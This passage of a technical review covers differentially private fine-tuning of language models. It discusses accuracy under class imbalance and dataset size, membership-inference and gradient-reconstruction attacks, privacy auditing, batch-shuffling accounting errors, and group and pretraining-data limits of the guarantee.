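| F1 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.480 |
| Hateful comments found | 62.3% | 46.9% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Other comments wrongly flagged | 12.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 6.9% |

Accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but the share of hateful comments the model found fell by 25 points. A classifier that never flagged anything would have had 71.6% accuracy.

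Among the standard sentence tasks, CoLA is the imbalanced one, and about 70% of its sentences are grammatical. Faustini and colleagues balanced the training set by discarding grammatical sentences and left the test set unchanged. This shrank an already small training set by 41%, from 8,551 sentences to 5,056, and the MCC was still modest and erratic.

Giving rare classes more weight in the loss avoids discarding data, but it works poorly with DP-SGD if clipping affects nearly every gradient, because the larger weight lengthens a gradient and clipping shortens it back to C. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) tested several remedies and found that training on private synthetic data with balanced classes worked well. Class-weighted training was an alternative for high-dimensional data, where synthetic data is harder to produce.

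GPT-2's pretraining task is extremely imbalanced because a few words are very common and thousands are rare. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang and Zhiyanov, 2025) builds on the finding that Adam learns rare classes faster than plain gradient descent. Heavy noise makes DP-Adam behave much like DP-SGD, so private training probably loses some of that advantage.

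### Unequal harm to groups

Imbalance within a class also matters. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of sentiment analysis more on tweets written in African-American English than on other tweets. Classes on which a model trained without differential privacy already did badly tended to lose the most accuracy.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an under-represented one. In another experiment, men lost more accuracy than women, although the non-private model was less accurate for women. Small groups and groups for which the non-private model is less accurate are therefore at higher risk, but they don't always lose the most accuracy.

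Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper bound on the test loss for each group in a simple model of the data. The part due to privacy is proportional to

1 / (γ × F)

when other quantities are equal. Here γ is the group's share of the training data and F is the strength of the feature that identifies its class, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Halving a group's share therefore doubles this part of the bound, and so does halving the strength of its feature. They also found that accuracy can fall suddenly even though the loss rises smoothly, because an example counts as correct until its score crosses the boundary between classes. This may be why accuracy on SST-2 fell so steeply between neighbouring values of σ, although the proofs cover small two-layer networks and not transformers.

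How unequal the harm looks depends on the measure. In the study by Islam and colleagues, one fairness measure improved under strict privacy, but mainly because the model found fewer toxic comments in nearly every group. Measures based on how well the model ranked comments got worse. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that private training reduced stereotyping when models scored sentences, but not consistently when they wrote text or answered questions.

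### Dataset size

At a fixed σ and batch size B, a smaller dataset has a higher sampling rate q, so each example is used in a larger share of the updates and ε rises. The table shows the results of the Rényi formulas for three datasets with σ = 1, B = 128, three epochs and δ = 0.00001.

| Dataset | Training examples | q | Updates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, balanced | 5,056 | 2.5% | 119 | 2.4 |
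| SST-2 | 67,349 | 0.19% | 1,579 | 0.8 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 0.03% | 9,204 | 0.6 |

CoLA has four times the ε of MNLI, but MNLI gets 77 times as many updates. If the gradients are equally informative, the extra updates make MNLI's ratio of useful to random movement about nine times better. CoLA would need 233 epochs to match MNLI's number of updates, which would raise its ε much further.

The number of updates may explain the reversal between IMDb and SNLI better than local cues do. With batches of 32, one epoch is about 780 updates on IMDb and 17,000 on SNLI. Full fine-tuning adds noise to the most weights, so it benefits most from the extra updates. The hate-speech results also fit this explanation. When Islam and colleagues trained on 216,501 comments from a second dataset, Jigsaw, the share of toxic comments detected fell by 4 percentage points at ε = 9, compared with 15 points on their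 first dataset, which is an eighth of that size.

The CoLA results of Faustini and colleagues are weak evidence about the effect of dataset size alone, because they trained BERT with a learning rate of only 0.000005. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so no weight could move more than about 0.002 over roughly 395 updates. That is a tenth of the standard deviation with which BERT's new classification weights typically start (0.02), so the model could learn little. Li and colleagues tested only GLUE tasks with more than 10,000 training examples, which excludes CoLA, so their good results do not show how well private training works on a dataset that small.

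Private fine-tuning can work with a small dataset. In experiments by Sha and colleagues, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on 1,024 private examples reached 76.3% accuracy on MNLI at ε = 1. Those runs made about 62 passes over the data, and the default set-up included 300 updates without noise before private training began.

### How well the task matches pretraining

Rewording a classification task as filling in a blank makes it more like the model's pretraining task. The classifier then uses the pretrained output layer instead of a new one, keeping only the scores for one chosen word per category. For the sentence-pair tasks, Li and colleagues put the blank between the two sentences and compared "Yes" with "No", adding "Maybe" for the neutral category in MNLI. They took these wordings from earlier work because searching for better ones on the private data would use some of the privacy budget.

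At ε = 3, the accuracies were:

| Model and output | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, new layer | 86.1% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, fill in the blank | 91.9% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, new layer | 90.7% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, fill in the blank | 93.0% | 90.8% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The gain is largest on SST-2. With a new layer, RoBERTa-base scored 86.1% there at ε = 3 and 85.9% at ε = 8, so the short run of about 200 updates probably limits its accuracy more than the noise does.

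In Xu and Chen's theoretical model, private fine-tuning also works less well as the features of the private task differ more from those of the pretraining data, and public pretraining does not guarantee an improvement.

### Why two studies disagree about full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning collapsed on IMDb for Senge and colleagues, but it worked on SST-2 for Li and colleagues. The two studies agree better on inference, with 77% on SNLI at ε = 1 and 82.5% on MNLI at ε = 3. Their set-ups for sentiment differed in almost every respect:

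| | Senge and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base and large |
| Data | 25,000 long reviews | 67,349 short sentences |
| Privacy | ε = 1, 2, 5 | ε = 3, 8 |
| Batch size | 32 or fewer | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | best of a range from 0.1 to 0.00001 | around 0.001 |
| Clipping norm C | not stated | 0.1 |
| Output | new layer | new layer or fill in the blank |

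The output layer cannot explain the collapse, because Li and colleagues got 86% with a new output layer. The learning rate is a less likely cause than it first appears. Senge and colleagues found that low rates fail sooner under privacy, but they searched a wide range of rates for each model at ε = 1. They reused the selected rates at ε = 2 and 5, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat there. The effect of clipping is impossible to judge without their value of C.

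Differences in batch size are the most likely explanation. Training on IMDb for three epochs with B = 32 requires σ of about 0.9 to reach ε = 1, and the noise in each update then has a norm of about 260C. In Li and colleagues' SST-2 runs, the norm is about 9C. Senge and colleagues halved the batch size, repeatedly if necessary, whenever a private run did not fit in memory. Full fine-tuning on long reviews uses the most memory, so the run that collapsed probably had one of the smallest batches. Accumulating clipped gradients over several smaller batches would have avoided the need to reduce the batch size.

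Faustini and colleagues trained only BERT's top layers, and the model stayed near 80% on IMDb at ε = 1. This agrees with Senge and colleagues' result for partial training but does not test full fine-tuning. Repeating the collapsed IMDb run with batches of about 1,000 would test the batch-size explanation directly.

Differences between tasks remain in newer models such as LLaMA-3.2-1B, which lost more than twice as much accuracy on MNLI as on news topics. But part of any reported gap may come from the training settings. *DP-Forward* (2023), which proposes adding noise to a model's internal signals instead of its gradients, used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.00002 and C = 1 in all its experiments on SST-2, IMDb and QQP. Those are normal settings for BERT without privacy, so private fine-tuning can probably do better than the paper's DP-SGD baseline on all three tasks.

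## What does a small noise multiplier protect against?

With an ε in the hundreds, as for BERT on SST-2 at σ near 0.1, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. Yet attacks on such models often fail. This is possible because ε bounds what an attacker can learn if they know every other training example and see every noisy update, while the attacks researchers run use much less information. When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the noise destroyed the information or the attack was weak.

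### What the attacks measure

An attacker needs only the finished model to attempt membership inference, which means guessing whether a sentence was in the training data. The attack is usually scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training sentence above a random sentence that wasn't in the training data. An AUC of 50% is no better than random guessing, and 100% is perfect.

Gradient reconstruction needs more access, because the attacker must see the gradients computed during training. In federated learning, several parties train one model together and share gradients instead of data, so anyone who sees a gradient can try to reconstruct the sentence that produced it. ROUGE-L scores the reconstruction from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shares with the original in the same order.

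Extraction tests apply to models that generate text. Researchers plant made-up sentences in the training data, then measure how much more probability the trained model assigns to them than to similar sentences that were not in the data.

An organisation that trains on its own servers and publishes only a finished classifier faces membership inference, but nobody outside sees its gradients.

### Membership inference

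Faustini and colleagues ran three membership attacks on BERT and GPT-2. Two of them use the model's output, along with other models trained on similar data, to judge whether a sentence was in the training set. These two did so badly against normally trained models that the team deliberately overfitted the non-private models, using more epochs or smaller batches. Even then, their best AUC was about 61, for GPT-2 on CoLA, and neither got above 52 on SST-2.

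On CoLA, the smallest noise nearly stopped these attacks. At σ = 0.024, where the accountant gave an ε of a million, GPT-2's AUC fell from 60.8 to 52.0. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 15.8 points to 2.3, leaving little overfitting to exploit. On IMDb, GPT-2's AUC fell only from 56.7 to 55.2. No run used clipping without noise, so clipping may explain much of the drop on CoLA. The private SST-2 results are even weaker evidence, because BERT probably learned almost nothing in those small runs and so had little to leak.

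The third attack compares the model's loss on a sentence with its loss on slightly altered versions. It did better on SST-2 than the other two, with an AUC of 64.3 against BERT fine-tuned without noise, 58.7 at σ = 0.101 and 52.6 at σ = 0.478. So the claim that membership inference fails on SST-2 even without noise is true for two of the three attacks.

This attack gave meaningless results on CoLA. Its AUC against GPT-2 was 17.2 without noise and 15.6 at σ = 3.06, where ε = 1. Reversing every guess at that noise level would give an AUC of 84.4, but ε = 1 caps the AUC of any membership attack at about 73 when the training and non-training sentences come from the same population. Here they came from different populations, because Faustini and colleagues balanced grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the training set but left the test set mostly grammatical. The attack was probably detecting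 that difference instead of membership.

An average score such as AUC can also fail to reveal serious leaks. An attack that identified 1% of the training sentences with certainty and guessed at random on the rest would have an AUC of 50.5%, where chance is 50%.

### Rebuilding sentences from gradients

Faustini and colleagues also tested two reconstruction attacks. Decepticons assumes a dishonest server that sends out a rigged model, and the team added noise to the embedding layers that this attack exploits. LAMP needs no rigged model. It searches for text whose gradient resembles the observed one, guided by a language model, and here the attacker saw the gradients of all the weights. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

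| σ | ε from the accountant | Membership AUC (altered-sentence attack) | Decepticons, ROUGE-L | LAMP, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | – | 64.3 | 0.750 | 0.652 |
| 0.042 | 1,000,000 | 61.7 | 0.006 | 0.458 |
| 0.078 | 100,000 | 60.5 | 0.002 | 0.333 |
| 0.101 | 10,000 | 58.7 | 0.002 | 0.268 |
| 0.137 | 1,000 | 56.9 | 0.002 | 0.183 |
| 0.254 | 100 | 53.2 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 0.478 | 10 | 52.6 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
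| 1.00 | 1 | 52.0 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Decepticons' score dropped sharply at the smallest noise tested and reached its floor at about σ = 0.1. LAMP's score declined smoothly, and it still recovered some text until σ was about 0.25. On IMDb it scored only 0.069 even without noise, because long reviews are much harder to reconstruct.

ROUGE-L can understate what an attacker learns. At σ = 0.014, LAMP reconstructed the CoLA sentence "who has seen my snorkel?" as "whokel scene has mynorkel?". This scores 0.222, but a reader would guess most of the original from it.

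### Two LAMP studies that disagree

Li, Xu and Dras ran LAMP on the same model and dataset and concluded that DP-SGD gives limited protection. Their ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 85.6 without a defence to 64.9 at σ = 0.5, where Faustini and colleagues measured a score near zero.

If a gradient has length at most C, and each coordinate carries noise with standard deviation σC, then an attacker who sees the noisy gradient learns on average at most 1/(2σ²) nats, or about 0.72/σ² bits, about the sentence behind it. This limit is the mean privacy loss of one noisy sum, and it applies to every possible attack, whatever the number of weights. It takes very roughly 40 to 80 bits to identify an eight-word phrase, even for someone who knows which words tend to follow which.

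| σ | Most bits one noisy gradient can reveal | LAMP score, Li, Xu and Dras |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,200 | 68.3 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 66.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 64.9 |

At σ = 0.5, LAMP also scored 75 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order. Three bits are too few to recover three quarters of the words in a film-review phrase, so the gradients that Li, Xu and Dras attacked cannot have been both clipped to C = 1 and noised at σ = 0.5.

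The flat scores support this. LAMP's score changed by 3.4 points over a fifty-fold range of σ, which is well within chance for a test on ten sentences. When the attack used only the gradients of the Transformer layers, its score rose from 65.9 to 70.5 as σ grew. Something common to all four private runs, and independent of σ, cut the score by about 17 points.

The most likely explanation is that Li, Xu and Dras added noise while training the model, then attacked clean gradients from the finished model. They describe training BERT with DP-SGD to measure accuracy, but do not explain exactly how they added noise to the gradients they attacked. Leaving out clipping would also leak more information, though the score should still have fallen as σ rose. The cause is unconfirmed, but their result is weak evidence that DP-SGD fails at σ = 0.5.

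The scores of Faustini and colleagues fit the limit much better. The limit is about 120 bits at σ = 0.078, 38 at σ = 0.137 and 11 at σ = 0.254, and the LAMP attack stopped working between σ = 0.137 and σ = 0.254. These limits hold if they clipped the attacked gradients to C = 1, as in their training runs. A gradient with a larger norm would reveal more at the same σ.

### Planted sentences

Li, Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction on GPT-2 with the E2E restaurant data. They planted sentences ending in about five words drawn at random from a list of ten, which gives roughly 100,000 possible endings. Exposure measures how highly the model ranks the planted ending among the alternatives, on a logarithmic scale. An exposure of about 17 means an attacker could probably extract the ending.

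For sentences repeated 10 times in the training data, exposure was 17.22 without privacy and 1.32 at ε = 3. An ending the model had never seen would rank at random, so its exposure would average 1.44. By this measure, the private model had learned nothing detectable about the planted sentences.

The result is stronger than the guarantee requires, because group privacy raises ε from 3 to as much as 30 for a sentence that appears 10 times, and an ε of 30 rules out almost nothing. But the test provides little evidence about very small noise, such as σ = 0.1, because ε = 3 needs σ of roughly 0.7 or more at the batch sizes that Li and colleagues used.

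### Equal ε, unequal memorisation

Two models with the same ε can memorise very different amounts of their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large on 33,508 Enron emails, and Llama-2 on question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. For each ε from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted σ to keep ε fixed. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in test loss.

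One Llama-2 model at ε = 8 revealed more than 80% of the authors' genres when prompted, while others at the same ε revealed little. For GPT-2, the team measured memorisation by dividing the length of a secret, such as an email signature with a phone number, by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. For the small GPT-2, the standard deviation of this score across settings rose from 0.06 at ε = 1 to 0.41 at ε = 8. Random seeds caused about half as much variation as the settings did.

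Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate increased memorisation. In a regression on the small GPT-2 at ε = 4, the coefficients were 0.13 for batch size, 0.37 for steps and 0.51 for learning rate, each on a log scale. Doubling the learning rate added about four times as much memorisation as doubling the batch size. For a fixed amount of compute, training with a larger batch for fewer steps led to less memorisation.

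A larger σ can therefore go with more memorisation. In another calculation by Hu and colleagues, with 180,000 examples and batches of 4,096, reaching ε = 4 requires σ = 0.80 for 150 steps and σ = 1.43 for 2,000 steps. Their regression predicts that the model trained for 2,000 steps would memorise more despite the larger σ. The settings they found to increase memorisation (larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates) are also the ones that people recommend for accuracy.

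The total signal-to-noise ratio η gives one reason to expect this. Two of the earlier SST-2 plans had ε = 3, but η was 0.09 with batches of 128 and 0.47 with the full dataset at every step. An attacker who sees every update can add up how far each one points towards the target sentence's gradient. If that gradient always has length C and a fixed direction, the attack's AUC is Φ(η), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A higher η therefore preserves more signal for this attacker as well as for the model, and the AUC is about 53 for the small batches and 68 for the full dataset.

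With small batches and a small σ, much of ε accounts for rare runs that happen to use a given training sentence unusually often, whereas long training with a larger σ leaks a little in every run. Hu and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that models with the same ε at one δ can have different ε at every other δ.

These findings are consistent with the guarantee, which covered one email at a time, because each Enron secret appeared in between 24 and 925 emails. For a string in 24 emails, the guarantee weakens from ε = 4 to as much as ε = 96. Example-level differential privacy therefore gives no useful guarantee for a phone number that appears in hundreds of emails.

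### Auditing

An auditor tries to measure the privacy loss directly by planting some sentences in the training data, leaving similar ones out, and attacking the model to tell which were planted. The auditor then works out the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. If the attack correctly flags a fraction TPR of the planted sentences and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the others, then, ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln(TPR/FPR).

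The number of test sentences limits the ε that an audit can demonstrate. If the attack wrongly flags none of 1,000 sentences that were not in the training data, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3% at 95% confidence. The highest ε the audit can then demonstrate is ln(1/0.003), or 5.8, however badly the model leaks, so it could not confirm an ε in the hundreds.

Hu and colleagues audited the small GPT-2 at ε = 4 and 8, using seven combinations of settings with four seeds each. They had access only to the finished model. With full fine-tuning, the audit mostly gave a lower bound on ε above 1, but with LoRA it often gave no useful bound.

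The audited bound on ε varied with the settings but had little correlation with memorisation (rank correlation −0.13 at ε = 8). Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased memorisation but lowered the audited ε. It also worsened the model's test loss. Because the audit relies on differences in loss, its result seems to depend on how well the model learned. A low audited ε may therefore reflect a poorly trained model.

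### Why a large ε may still stop attacks

The simplest reason is that, before seeing the model, an attacker is much less likely to guess a training sentence than to guess whether a given sentence was in the training data. Suppose the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a sentence. A model trained without that sentence does not improve the chance, and training on it can multiply the chance by at most e^ε, plus δ. At ε = 8 the attacker's chance is therefore at most about 0.3%, whereas the chance of correctly guessing membership can rise from 50% to 99.97%.

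*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes et al., 2023) derives a bound on reconstruction that is specific to DP-SGD and presents an attack that comes close to it. This work also supports the findings on GPT-2. Hu and colleagues note that, at the same ε, a higher sampling rate or more steps makes reconstruction more likely to succeed.

None of this helps at ε = 500, because e^500 is larger than the number of 40-token texts that BERT's vocabulary allows, so the bound permits perfect reconstruction. Any protection at σ = 0.1 has to come from what the attacker does not know.

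Lowy and colleagues made that argument for membership inference in 2024. They proposed a weaker definition of privacy that assumes the attacker is unsure what else is in the dataset. For two standard mechanisms, they showed that a large ε often corresponds to a much smaller value under this definition.

The other sentences in a batch also help hide the target sentence. Suppose a batch has 128 sentences, and the other 127 clipped gradients vary independently along the direction of the target sentence's gradient, each with a standard deviation of 0.1C. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.1C × √127, or 1.13C, in that direction, which is about eleven times the added noise at σ = 0.1. To an attacker who knows nothing about those sentences, the update looks about as noisy as one with σ = 1.1. It would look nearly as noisy with no added noise, which may be why simple membership attacks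 also fail on ordinary models.

This protection is weakest for unusual sentences, which may well be the most sensitive. If a sentence contains a name or rare word that no other sentence in the batch uses, only that sentence changes the word's entry in BERT's input embedding table. The other 127 examples do nothing to obscure that change, so only the noise hides the word.

### What a failed attack leaves open

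Many attacks have failed at large ε, but a better one may succeed. *TIGER* (2026) describes a newer reconstruction attack on current transformer models. When noise was added to the gradients, an older attack, DAGER, scored almost zero, while the new one still had a ROUGE-1 above 70% at noise levels up to 0.001. DAGER failed at that level because of its method, not because the gradients lacked information.

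An attack can also fail because its settings were not tuned. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, tuning raised LAMP's ROUGE-1 against BERT-large from 17.3 to 76.4, with frozen embeddings and dropout on. The paper's own attack, Grab, learns which signals dropout turned off. It still reached a ROUGE-1 of about 55 on CoLA with 32 sentences in the batch, so batching offers only partial protection.

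Tests of noise as a defence often omit part of DP-SGD, which makes their noise levels hard to compare. *SOMP* (2026) found that reconstruction of film-review sentences from GPT-2 gradients worsened quickly as noise increased. That experiment added noise without clipping each example's gradient, so its σ is not a noise multiplier.

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) reports that adding noise or deleting small gradient entries held earlier attacks to a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.37 in most cases. Noise also lowered classifier accuracy from 0.64–0.94 to 0.19–0.88, so the noise that gave this protection may have made some models too inaccurate to use.

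The limit on bits is more reliable than a list of failed attacks because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limit grows each time a sentence is used in training. Over four epochs, a sentence typically enters four batches, so at σ = 0.1 the updates can reveal up to about 290 bits about it to an attacker who knows the rest of each batch. That is enough to rebuild a short sentence, although LAMP recovered only about a quarter of one from a single gradient. At σ = 0.5, the four updates can reveal at most about 12 bits, which is too few to rebuild a sentence but more than enough to determine whether it was in the training data.

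## When is the true privacy loss larger than the reported one?

A reported ε depends on assumptions about the code and data that a privacy accountant cannot check. The one that most often fails is about how the program forms batches. Accountants usually assume that the program draws each example independently, but much training code shuffles the dataset each epoch and cuts it into equal batches. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that this difference can make the true ε several times the reported one when σ is small.

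### Why shuffling protects less

Differential privacy has to hold even if the attacker controls every example except the target. Suppose the attacker gives every other example a clipped gradient of −1 along some direction, while the target's is +1. With shuffled batches of 128, a batch without the target sums to −128, while the target's batch sums to −126 because the target's +1 replaces a −1. At σ = 0.5, this gap of 2 is four standard deviations of the noise, and noise alone raises a sum by at least that much only about once in 30,000 times. The attacker can therefore often find the target's batch even among 10,000 batches.

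When examples are drawn independently, the target doesn't replace another example, so its batch's sum differs by only 1 from what the attacker expects. That is two standard deviations of the noise, and noise alone moves about 230 of 10,000 sums that far, so it hides the target much better.

Chua and colleagues compared ε for independent draws and shuffling over 10,000 steps in one epoch, with δ = 0.000001. At σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for independent draws and above 10.99 for shuffling. Keeping the data in a fixed order gives 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for independent draws and above 0.26 for shuffling. The ratio is still large, but both values are small enough that few people would worry.

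The order reverses when σ is very small. Chua and colleagues proved that at large enough ε, even a fixed order gives a better guarantee than independent draws. Their formula for fixed batches also gives a ceiling on ε for shuffled ones, because shuffling never makes the guarantee worse. For Faustini and colleagues' BERT run on SST-2, with 4 epochs and δ = 0.00001, the comparison is:

| σ | ε with independent draws | Ceiling on ε with shuffled batches |
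|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.478 | about 10 | 26 |
| 0.101 | above 500 | 280 |

At σ = 0.101, a shuffled run has the advantage of using each example exactly four times, while independent draws occasionally use an example far more often. Neither value of ε is a useful guarantee.

The true privacy loss can still exceed the reported one when each step draws a fresh batch of fixed size but the accounting assumes that each example is included independently. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ε is above 10 with fixed-size batches and about 1 with independent inclusion.

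### Audits of published settings

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, looked for this gap in published work. They found that Li and colleagues' code used a data loader that shuffles, although the accounting assumed independent draws. They then audited the published settings by simulating the noisy sums under the worst-case attacker, ten million times per setting:

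| Task | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Reported ε | Measured lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

About two thirds of 101 settings from Li and colleagues and a paper on image classification showed a substantial gap. The SST-2 row lists 10 epochs, but Li and colleagues trained for 3, so 9.80 may not describe their published model. With 3 epochs at σ = 0.79 the ceiling is about 11, so the true ε could still be well above 3.

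The size of the gap depends on what the attacker can do. When Annamalai and colleagues trained real (non-language) models and let the attacker insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the reported one. When the attacker could also insert one gradient into each of the other batches, the measured ε for a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1 was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An organisation that releases only a finished classifier therefore has little evidence of extra leakage in practice, but its stated guarantee may still be false.

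Incomplete shuffling can make the true privacy loss larger than the reported one. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order. At a reported ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.29 for shuffling within a buffer of 1,000 examples and 1.00 for shuffling the order of batches. A search of public code on GitHub, mostly for training without privacy, found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that shuffle before batching.

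### Better ways to form batches

The simplest remedy is to draw batches the way the accountant assumes. Opacus does this by default. TensorFlow Privacy, Google's equivalent library, has a function that reports ε with a reminder that the figure assumes independent draws. Chua and colleagues note that Opacus's method works well only when the program can quickly fetch any example. That is a serious limit for web-scale corpora, but SST-2 and even MNLI fit easily in memory.

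Drawing examples independently also produces batches of varying size, which some hardware handles badly. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum size, dropped examples at random from larger batches and padded smaller ones with dummy examples. A small increase in δ accounts for the dropped examples. On 46 million advertising records, models trained with these batches performed about as well as models trained with shuffled ones at the same σ. If the same holds for BERT, the accuracy figures in papers that shuffled remain valid, and only their reported ε is wrong.

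Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, keep much of the convenience of shuffling by putting each example into one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the other examples. Every example still appears exactly once, but the positions of the others no longer reveal the target's position. The privacy guarantee was similar to or better than that of independent draws in the settings they tested.

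*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) extends the idea to whole runs by using each example in exactly k randomly chosen steps. Fixing k removes the extra privacy loss from the rare examples that independent draws use unusually often. In a run with 176 steps and three uses of each example, close to the three-epoch SST-2 plan with batches of 1,024, the σ needed falls from 0.560 to 0.506 for ε = 8 and from 0.787 to 0.738 for ε = 3. The advantage disappears at large σ.

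No sampling scheme makes very small noise safe against the worst-case attacker. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that one epoch of M shuffled updates needs

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or else the attacker gains a substantial advantage. SST-2 with batches of 128 has M = 526, which gives a threshold of 0.28. Below that, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can tell whether the target was in the data at least 72% of the time after a single epoch. The same limit holds for independent draws up to a constant factor.

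### The cost of trying many settings

People usually try several combinations of learning rate, batch size and clipping norm. Suppose a team trains ten models at ε = 3 each and publishes the one that scores best on private data. That choice depends on all ten runs, so ε = 3 no longer bounds the privacy loss of the published model. Basic composition gives ε = 30, and Rényi accounting gives about 11 if the noise is large, as in the full-batch SST-2 plan with η = 0.47.

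Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, found a much cheaper way. The team draws the number of runs K at random, picks a setting at random for each run, and releases only the best result. If K follows a logarithmic distribution, the Rényi cost at order α becomes

ε′(α) = ε(α) + (1 − 1/β)·ε(β) + ln(1/γ)/β + ln(E[K])/(α − 1)

Here ε(α) is the privacy loss of one run, β is a second order that the analyst chooses freely, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the average number of runs, E[K]. For the same full-batch plan with an average of ten runs, the total ε is about 4.9. But K is often small. With this distribution, the team would get only one run about 27% of the time and would then have to accept whatever setting it happened to pick.

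The bound holds only if K, the number of runs, is random. A team that keeps trying settings until it likes the result can't use this formula and has to count the privacy loss of every run.

Tuning on public data adds no privacy loss, because the choice of settings doesn't depend on the private examples. Li and colleagues got a similar benefit by reusing settings tuned on restaurant descriptions. Their ε for SST-2 needs no correction for those earlier trials, but the ε for the restaurant data would need one if that data were private. Reused settings may also suit the new task poorly.

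### One sentence or one person

The guarantee protects one training example, and a person may have contributed many. Chua and colleagues quote the rule for two records: if a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one, it is (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε))-private for two. Applying the same argument k times gives

(kε, δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)))

If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one sentence, a person who wrote 10 sentences has an ε of 10. The probability of a given model can then change by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for one sentence. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become 99.995% sure, instead of 73%. δ also grows by a factor of about 12,800, to 0.13, and a guarantee that allows a 13% chance of unbounded failure is not worth having.

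This rule is pessimistic because it doesn't take the training method into account. For a full-batch run with large noise, in which all ten sentences always push the weights in the same direction, a direct calculation gives δ of about 0.004 at ε = 10. Holding δ at 0.00001 instead gives ε of about 14.

SST-2 has this problem because most of its 67,349 training examples are phrases cut from roughly 7,000 sentences, about ten per sentence on average. A reported ε = 1 on SST-2 applies to a single phrase, so the guarantee for a reviewer's whole sentence is closer to the figures above.

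A developer who wants to protect people can treat all of one person's sentences as a single record. Training then samples people instead of sentences, adds up each person's gradients and clips the total to C, so σ and the accountant work as before. The dataset has fewer records, so the same σ gives a larger ε. Capping the number of sentences per person and applying the group privacy rule is simpler, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the cap rises.

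### The pretraining data

Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. BERT and GPT-2 were pretrained without clipping or noise, so the guarantee does not cover people mentioned in the pretraining text. If a sentence appears in both datasets, the noise added during fine-tuning cannot hide what the model learned from it during pretraining.

The reasons for accepting this are mostly practical. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey, reports that private fine-tuning of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 has reduced their usefulness only modestly. Results are far worse without pretraining, as the restaurant descriptions from GPT-2 showed. The guarantee for the fine-tuning data also holds mathematically, whatever the model learned earlier.

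Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Position*, question whether training on text scraped from the web should count as preserving privacy. A web page may contain a phone number that someone other than its owner posted, or an old message whose author never expected a language model to learn it. They warn that calling the resulting models "private" could cause harm and erode public trust in differential privacy.

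They also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well the method works on sensitive data, which web text may represent poorly. This applies to the evidence on BERT and GPT-2, because film reviews and Quora questions resemble the text these models learned from much more than psychiatric notes do. The accuracy lost on medical data could therefore be larger. Their third objection is that the best results come from models too large for people to run themselves, so using them means sending private data to another company. That matters less for BERT-base, which runs on an ordinary laptop.

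The objection to web text is stronger for GPT-2 than for BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. For both models, it would be accurate to say that the fine-tuning is private with respect to a named dataset, but not that the model itself is private.

### Official guidance

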